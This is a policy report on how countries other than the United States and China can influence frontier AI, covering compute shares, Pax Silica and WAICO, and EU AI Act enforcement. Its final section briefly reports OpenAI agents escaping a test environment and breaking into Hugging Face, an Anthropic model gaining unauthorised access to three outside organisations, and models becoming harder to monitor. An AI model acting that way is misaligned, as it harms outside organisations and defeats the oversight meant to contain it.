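# The roles of countries outside the United States and China in frontier AI development

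## Which countries do not lead in frontier AI, and what could they do about it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating and analysing data, whereas older systems typically did one job. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build nearly all frontier models. Every other state, and the European Union (EU) as a bloc, is a non-leading jurisdiction. People and firms in these jurisdictions can use frontier models and can be harmed by their misuse, but a few foreign companies make the main decisions about how the models work.

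Some laws identify the most advanced models by the compute, or processing power, used to train them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI and takes its threshold from California's Senate Bill 53. That 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Both thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances, so a developer may cross them with a model that is well behind the best.

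### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need chips, electricity, data, skilled researchers and capital. The chips are specialised processors, usually counted in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the world has 17.1 million H100 equivalents, and the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The power capacity of AI data centres has reached 29.6 gigawatts, about equal to New York state's peak demand.

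Data and talent are more widely spread. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that most training data is already public, and that the expensive part is labelling and annotation by experts. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one now. The 87 include people who left for American laboratories years ago, so some are researchers these countries might win back rather than ones they employ. Stanford HAI reports that the flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, though the country still has more of them than any other.

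Capital is the harder problem. Developers seldom publish what a model costs, and outside estimates for 2026 differ. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts individual training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the year's leading training run would cost $1.1 billion, and *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, gives a figure of about $1.5 billion. The upward trend is clearer than the current cost, with the final training run becoming about 2.4 times as expensive each year since 2016.

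The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went on the final training of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data generation and other research. That estimate covers one company in one year, and spending has since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, though this covers all of the company's computing rather than one model.

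Training is a fixed cost. It comes to the same amount whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. Use is different, since every request takes some chip time and electricity, and the bill therefore grows with the number of users. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, puts the developer's decision in one line. A supplier will train a model only if

(p − c) × U ≥ F

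where p is the price of a unit of use, c the cost of providing it, U the expected use over the model's lifetime (with later use discounted) and F the cost of training. Suppose that F is $1.5 billion. Spread over ten million users, it comes to $150 each; over a billion users, $1.50. A developer in a small country can sell abroad, so population does not settle the matter, but it has to win those customers from American and Chinese firms that already serve them. The same arithmetic underlies the proposal by Abecassis and colleagues that several countries share one training bill.

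The fixed cost may be a smaller barrier for latecomers. Epoch AI notes that if most of the money is spent finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from the leaders could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

### Where the compute, the models and the money are

Abecassis and colleagues give 1,079,000 H100 equivalents for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) combined. The United States thus had nearly fourteen times as much as the other six G7 members. The three counts total about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total, so they seem to cover only the large clusters that outside researchers have identified.

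Estimates of each country's share of AI compute are more reliable than estimates of the totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. The report also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months, so a country has to keep buying chips to maintain its share.

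Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on the continent's future. Such estimates depend heavily on the unit used. Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 11% by the electrical power of its data centres but about 5% in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe's share is small by either measure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) judged that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe had less computing power combined than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known cluster in operation.

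An American company's data centre in Dublin counts as European by location but American by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Counts of models show a similar pattern but include a few more countries. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database as of February 2026, counts 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada and France. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives later figures from South Korea's science ministry of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years, which may explain the difference. Notable models are not always frontier models, because the database also includes models for high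 citation rates or historical significance. Brookings does not rank the Korean models with the best from the United States and China.

Private investment is the most lopsided measure and probably the least reliable. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the Stanford survey, gives $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. California alone drew $218 billion. But the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money, as Brookings warns, so the true gap between the two leaders is smaller. The comparison is still discouraging for other countries. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, while Brookings describes scattered national projects elsewhere in the low billions.

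### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on AI policy often call the stronger non-leading countries "middle powers". The term comes from diplomacy, where it has never had an agreed meaning. Some scholars rank states by material strength, while others look at behaviour, such as a habit of mediating and working through international institutions. France, Germany and Japan appear on some lists of great powers and some lists of middle powers.

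The term "middle power" usually has a narrower meaning in AI, but its definition is still disputed. One usage, which Schwab and colleagues trace to the policy analyst Anton Leicht, covers the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, instead uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern AI. Schwab and colleagues object to defining middle powers by wealth because this leaves out countries whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They therefore define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy models because of its market,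 regional influence or regulatory activity.

These definitions suit different questions. A wealth test identifies countries that could conceivably help pay for a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues' test identifies countries that have to govern models but cannot license the companies that make them. Kenya plainly belongs in the second group and not the first. A working definition has to cover both groups, so a middle power in AI is a non-leading jurisdiction with enough wealth, market size, technology or diplomatic weight to influence AI beyond its borders.

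France and Canada only just meet the position-based definition of a middle power. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but by outside estimates neither had trained one with 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, so Schwab and colleagues count both countries as middle powers. A single training run of that size could take either country out of the group, even if the resulting model were not as good as the best. France would still not be self-sufficient, because Mistral, according to Brookings, increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers.

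Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. Schwab and colleagues include Britain in their sample even though their test depends on where a developer has its headquarters, which makes sense only if they count the parent company's headquarters. Stanford HAI likewise credits DeepMind's work to Google when it ranks organisations.

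*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the activities of firms headquartered in a country from the activities that take place on its soil under foreign ownership. Swiss companies, for instance, have nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one; Vietnamese companies have one, while Vietnam hosts four. Neither kind of tie alone gives a government control. On this view, Britain hosts frontier research and the researchers who do it, but cannot assume it would have a say in what Google does with the results.

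### What these countries could do

Seven courses are open to a non-leading jurisdiction, and most governments will follow more than one.

- It can regulate, which means setting legal conditions for the models that companies offer on its market, as the EU does through the AI Act.
- It can test models through a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which looks for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.
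- Importing means buying access to closed models from abroad or downloading open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run.
- A country can build alone, as South Korea is trying to do by backing rival domestic consortia.
- Several countries can build together and split the fixed cost, with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as the usual precedents.
- Those that make something scarce, such as European lithography machines or South Korean memory chips, can bargain with it.
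- Finally, a government that both leaders trust can mediate between them and propose limits that each might accept.

Governments tend to call their efforts to build AI capacity the pursuit of sovereign AI, meaning capacity that a state controls well enough to use without another state's permission. Stanford HAI found that sovereignty had become a central organising principle of national AI policies in 2025.

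The main dispute is whether regulation is enough for countries that cannot build their own frontier models. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but concludes that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". A regulator can forbid a sale or attach conditions to it, but has much less power to make a foreign company supply a model, especially when that company's own government forbids it. In June 2026, an American export-control directive led Anthropic to briefly suspend two of its models for all users. Abecassis and colleagues go further and argue that countries without frontier models must choose between depending on foreign ones and falling behind those that use them.

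Chatham House holds that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence but can gain some control and leverage. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that middle powers can do little to constrain frontier developers through domestic law and that pursuing sovereignty is a misjudged reflex, but that they can usefully govern deployment. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful about law. They think countries could close many of the gaps in their own rules without waiting for an international agreement, although they find that few existing provisions bind the companies that build the models.

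Much of this disagreement seems to come from different ideas of what the rules are for. A state that wants to protect patients or borrowers from bad uses of AI can act through the hospitals and banks it already supervises, and needs no model of its own. But regulation can secure access to the best models, or a say in how developers train them, only to the extent that the developers need the country's market. A home-built model would help only if it were good enough for users to switch to when they lost access to the foreign one. Single training runs now cost perhaps a billion dollars or more, so few countries could keep a model at that level by themselves.

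## Is frontier AI a race between the United States and China?

Much of the debate about what other countries should do assumes that AI is a race between the United States and China. If that is right, a third country's main decision is which side to support. If it is mostly wrong, the country has more room to deal with both, and the pressure to choose comes from what the two governments believe rather than from the technology.

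### From a forecast to official language

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted that machine learning would unsettle relations between states in three ways. It would create vast businesses while destroying jobs, supply new weapons, and speed up science so much that one country might reach a breakthrough such as fusion power before others. He expected governments to respond by funding domestic champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for researchers. Hogarth mostly used "arms race" figuratively, for a competition in which the value of what each side builds depends partly on being ahead of the other. A literal arms race, in autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, was a smaller part of it.

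The essay was largely about countries like Britain. Google had bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and Hogarth asked whether the British government should have stopped the sale or should now try to reverse it. Some of the essay's reasoning now looks wrong. Hogarth thought Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete directly, because computing costs in the hundreds of millions were small relative to government budgets. Hogarth also expected the US government not to take antitrust action against Google and Amazon, but it has since sued both. The central forecast, that governments would come to treat AI as a matter of national power, has proved much more accurate.

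Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, published *AI Superpowers* in the same year. Lee argued that AI had moved from a period of discovery to one of application, in which plentiful data, aggressive entrepreneurs and official support would favour China. The New Statesman (2019) wrote that Lee saw the two countries as locked in an AI arms race. This is a stronger claim than the book makes, as it compares AI more with the arrival of electricity than with the Cold War. Lee was more pessimistic about other countries, predicting in a newspaper article that Hogarth quotes that most would be unable to tax the foreign companies whose AI displaced their workers. Each would have to ask the United States or China for welfare subsidies and would become that country's "economic dependent".

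The US government soon adopted similar language. In 2021 a commission created by Congress to study AI and national security concluded that "we must win the AI competition", a line that the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, cites as typical of AI nationalism. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to sustain "America's global AI dominance". That July his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in its first sentence.

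The Chinese government describes AI development differently. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but Premier Li Qiang, proposing a new international AI body in July 2025, warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued a month later sets targets for how widely the country should use AI, but none for overtaking the United States.

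### What would count as winning

Neither government has defined what winning the race would mean. In his July 2025 essay *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Anton Leicht finds three competing ideas of victory within each country. Each idea gives the leading country a different reason to share its models and chips or withhold them, so the three imply quite different treatment of other countries.

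| What winning means | What the leader does with models and chips | What a third country becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Keeps them within a small trusted circle | An ally, if it is hard to replace and can prevent leaks; otherwise a bystander |
| Economic dominance | Sells as widely as possible | A customer, if it earns enough elsewhere to pay |
| A sphere of influence | Sells on condition that the buyer shuts out the rival | An ally and supplier, trading minerals or manufacturing for access |

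The military version would be the most demanding for an ally. The ally would need secure data centres, enforced export controls and protection for model weights, and it would have to be so important to its patron's supply chain that cutting it off would seriously harm the patron. The economic version is the easiest for middle powers, which could buy from both sides, much as India has tried to do. Leicht sees little leverage for low-income countries under any of the three versions. Even their move into skilled digital work may not help, since AI threatens that work too.

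The hardest case is when the two leaders want different things. For example, the United States might guard its best models while China gives away slightly weaker ones. Another country would then have to choose between paying heavily to be at the frontier and settling for cheaper, weaker models. If it settles for the weaker models, it may later find that the guarded capabilities have become essential to its security.

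Which idea prevails depends partly on facts that nobody yet knows. Restricting access to models makes sense if their military uses matter more than their economic ones, if the best closed models stay well ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and if American-controlled chips remain scarce. In mid-2025, Leicht estimated that the best open-weight developers were about half a year behind the frontier, and he interpreted the Action Plan as an attempt to gain market share.

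American policy has since matched more than one strategy. The export-control directive of June 2026 that interrupted access to two Anthropic models fits the military idea, while Washington's coalition-building fits the sphere of influence. Leicht thought China was too far behind to restrict exports, but Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. A third country that plans around one strategy may therefore have to deal with another within a year or two.

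### How well the framing fits

Plenty of evidence supports the idea of some kind of two-sided contest. Epoch AI estimates that over four-fifths of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and China, and the two countries produce most of the notable models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, giving up revenue to slow a rival. These controls also affect other countries. Kazakhstan had to postpone its first national supercomputer while it waited for an American export licence.

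How close the race is depends on the measure. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

One objection is that companies, rather than countries, are racing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers and researchers, and would presumably continue to if China had no AI industry. Their interests can also differ from their government's. Hogarth recalls that Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018 after more than 4,000 employees protested. He thought Chinese companies were much more closely tied to national policy, and mentioned talk of the state taking 1% "special management shares" in them. Companies largely set the pace of development, but governments can decide who gets to use the results. The June 2026 directive showed that Washington can stop an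 American company's sales.

The supply chain also crosses borders. American developers depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with Dutch lithography machines, so neither country's AI industry is self-contained. Investment used to flow freely between the two countries as well. Hogarth quotes the researcher Jeff Ding, who found that American-backed deals in Chinese AI start-ups rose from 5 to 20 between 2016 and 2017, and Chinese-backed deals in American ones from 19 to 31. Those figures are now out of date, because the United States has restricted its citizens' investments in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, partly because officials had come to see such ties as a weakness. The belief that the two countries are in a race has therefore helped to separate their AI industries, which makes the description somewhat more accurate.

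Open-weight models also complicate the idea of a race, because a developer that releases its weights cannot keep the benefits to itself. Kazakhstan's two flagship language models, for example, build on weights that Meta released. The country with the most capable models may also not have the most widely used ones. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former Commerce Department official Saif Khan predicts that growing calls for AI sovereignty will lead much of the world, "at least on the margin", to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones. But releasing open-weight models may itself be a way of competing. Leicht suggests that China releases near-frontier models partly to undercut American market share.

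"Rivalry" is therefore easier to defend than "race". A race has a finish line, and AI has one only if the first country to build a much more powerful system gains an advantage that the other cannot overcome. People who expect AI to take over AI research, or to give a decisive edge in cyberwarfare, think this is likely. If advances spread within months, as they mostly have so far, being second matters much less.

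### Is talk of a race dangerous in itself?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separates the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. Even when nobody is racing, the rhetoric can do harm by creating a climate of fear in which governments find it harder to discuss risks with each other, and by presenting safety work as a delay the country must avoid. It can also start a race, since a government that hears its rival is racing has a reason to race too. An actual race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety, as some formal models also suggest, and would raise the risk of conflict. The paper proposes describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

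Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by which time the language of a race was official policy in Washington. The paper questions whether the United States and China are both racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. American companies and politicians often spoke as if they were, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government had made superintelligence a national goal. He worried that Americans would justify taking risks by pointing to a Chinese effort that did not exist, and that this would lead China to start one.

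Some people dispute the evidence. DeepSeek's founder has said the company aims to build artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. These are the companies' aims rather than the Chinese government's, so they do not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh. But a state that supports its national champions may end up pursuing their goals.

Another reply is that racing is dangerous, but the safer course is to win comfortably. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down and make powerful systems safe, whereas a lead of a few weeks would not. This works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and if trying to extend the lead does not push the other side to go faster. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's original paper gives reasons to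 doubt both. Much depends on what Chinese leaders intend, which outsiders can infer only from where the state sends its money and chips.

### Two coalitions

The race framing now shapes what the two powers ask of other countries. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to data centres. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. India signed in February, the European Commission signed for the EU in June, and Italy joined in July. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives a slightly different count of 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

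The declaration is not binding, so countries give up little by signing it. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement that goes further on policy. It commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That commitment is largely symbolic, but it is awkward for any country whose main influence over AI is its power to regulate.

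The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives more resilient supply chains and new opportunities for European business as reasons for joining. When India signed, the American under-secretary of state, Jacob Helberg, described the step as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Pax Silica aims to reduce dependency on China. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the initiative as the front end of an effort to promote the American technology stack, and notes that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. If that is right, members could reduce their reliance on Chinese minerals while increasing their reliance on American AI.

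Funding has been modest so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be small next to the $10 billion planned for a single data-centre site in Kazakhstan.

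Hosting projects can also be unpopular. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, describes demonstrations in the Philippines against a proposed hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Bean lists other complaints that the group is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed plurilateral effort.

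China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, and President Xi Jinping used the launch to promote Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts Pax Silica's offer of access to investment and shared controls with Beijing's offer of models to download. This contrast is slightly too simple, since anyone can download an open-weight model without joining an organisation. Beyond the models, WAICO can mainly offer a part in writing rules and, perhaps, better relations with Beijing.

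### Kazakhstan and the unsent letter

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, and three weeks later the country also became a founding member of WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at the Shanghai conference, after Xi, and said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI.

RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence institute, lists both American and Chinese suppliers, which makes the country's choice easy to understand. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and an American developer, Firebird, is to help build the $10 billion site, which the minister says will run 100,000 graphics processors. China supplies parts of several other layers of the AI stack. Kazakhstan also has critical minerals that Washington wants. Dealing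 with several powers at once has been Kazakhstan's policy for decades, as The Times of Central Asia notes.

On 14 August 2026, Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was that "you can't have it both ways".

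Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups, so the letter would have required just one known member to change course. Its larger purpose was probably to deter others from joining WAICO. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported later that month that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were resisting US pressure. Uzbekistan had signed up to WAICO and also wanted closer cooperation with the United States.

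The State Department declined to comment on the draft and has not publicly adopted its position. By early December 2026 there was no public report that it had sent the letter, and RUSI still listed Kazakhstan as a member of both groups in late October. The United States has instead continued to build the coalition in smaller groups. On 15 November it and nine partners signed a San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on areas ranging from AI adoption to technology security but does not specify how the signatories will carry out their commitments. The declaration refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, again without naming China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

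Kazakhstan was not among the ten, but neither was the EU, so Kazakhstan's absence is weak evidence that it was penalised. The United States can apply stronger pressure by refusing export licences for the Nvidia chips that Kazakhstan's computing plans depend on, whatever Kazakhstan has signed.

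## How far can rules reach models built abroad?

The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, even though it cannot license a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou. It can withhold access to about 450 million potential customers, much as the United States can withhold chips. Companies sometimes find it cheapest to meet the EU's conditions everywhere.

### How the Brussels Effect works

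Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread of European rules the Brussels Effect in 2012. Bradford argues that it depends on five conditions. The market must be too valuable to abandon, and the regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that meets them also satisfies other governments. They must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, rather than to capital or factories. Finally, a separate European version of the product must cost more than it saves.

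The last condition comes down to a comparison of two costs. Suppose that obeying a European rule in the rest of the world as well would cost a company an extra W, and that keeping a separate version for Europe would cost D. A company that stays in Europe will follow the rule worldwide if

W < D

If applying the European rule outside Europe would cost a company $50 million a year and keeping a separate version for Europe would cost $200 million, the company will apply the rule everywhere. If the separate version requires only an extra set of documents that costs $1 million, the company will keep the two versions apart. In either case, it will stay in Europe only if its profits there exceed the cost of obeying the rule in Europe plus the smaller of these two costs.

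Bradford also describes a second route, in which other legislatures copy the EU's law. This can happen even when companies could easily make a separate version of the product for the EU. Multinational companies that already follow the European rule may lobby for it at home so that their local competitors have to follow it too.

Some of the conditions for the Brussels Effect clearly hold for AI. The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, so a developer cannot escape it by training a model elsewhere. Europe's market size is a less secure condition. *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), warns that the effect will weaken if Europe's share of the world market shrinks. But the main dispute is about whether developers can follow EU rules in Europe and different rules elsewhere.

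### Can a developer comply in Europe alone?

Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether the EU's AI rules change what companies do elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that AI differs from data protection. To satisfy the EU's privacy law, companies had to rebuild their storage, consent systems and data pipelines, and running a weaker parallel system for other countries then made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and supply the full risk assessments and disclosures only to Europeans. The expensive part is already done, so treating other markets differently adds little cost. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

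The two positions are closer than they look. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model to reduce its risks, though only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect training. How far the rules reach therefore depends on the duty. A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities to comply with EU rules also has the results for every other market. Protecting the model's weights from theft is also hard to confine to Europe, because a thief needs only one copy. Paperwork, copyright disclosures and incident reports are easy to confine, as are many filters between the user and the model, which a company can switch on by region.

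A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It objected mainly to uncertainty over privacy law, but a developer could respond to the AI Act in the same way. Europeans would then lose access to the product, and it would be no safer for people elsewhere.

Even if developers apply the Code's measures worldwide, the EU may not be the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks for catastrophic risks in 2023, well before the Code existed. The EU's main effect may have been to make such practices harder to abandon.

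### What the AI Act requires

The Act has two sets of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply above the 10^25 threshold, where the Act presumes "systemic risk". A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the line. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

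- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

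Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter is for models with systemic risk and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level and hold it back if the risk is too high. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days.

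CFG lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the signatories. France's Mistral also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories that August. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act, but have to show compliance some other way.

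The Code is detailed, but its legal force is limited. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised European standard would do that, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the Code's rules for models, the most detailed in their sample, bind only the companies that chose to sign it.

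The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, weakened the Code further by removing the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU. The Commission could have used that power to extend the Code to companies such as Meta. The Omnibus also required certain providers to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office rather than through national authorities. Its best-known change postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

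The amendment kept the Article 55 duties, the 10^25 presumption and the August 2026 enforcement date. The reported delay to the EU's AI law therefore applied to hospitals and employers but not to frontier developers.

### What the Commission has enforced so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had sent requests for information but had not fined a frontier developer, restricted a model or opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January.

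In June, before the powers took effect, the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel on general-purpose models, according to European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doubts about the US–China race appear above. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in Europe. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected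 companies to be ready.

The first real test came from two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

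It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents at all, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the two incidents. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the companies had meant their tests to be isolated. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would probably be easier to make about a model already on sale in Europe, because its provider must keep assessing and reducing its risks.

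If the lawyers are right, the Act would give the EU little authority over the period before release, when a developer learns what its model can do. That would be a large gap, because a model can cause harm before release, as these incidents showed, and developers use their most capable systems internally for some time before selling them.

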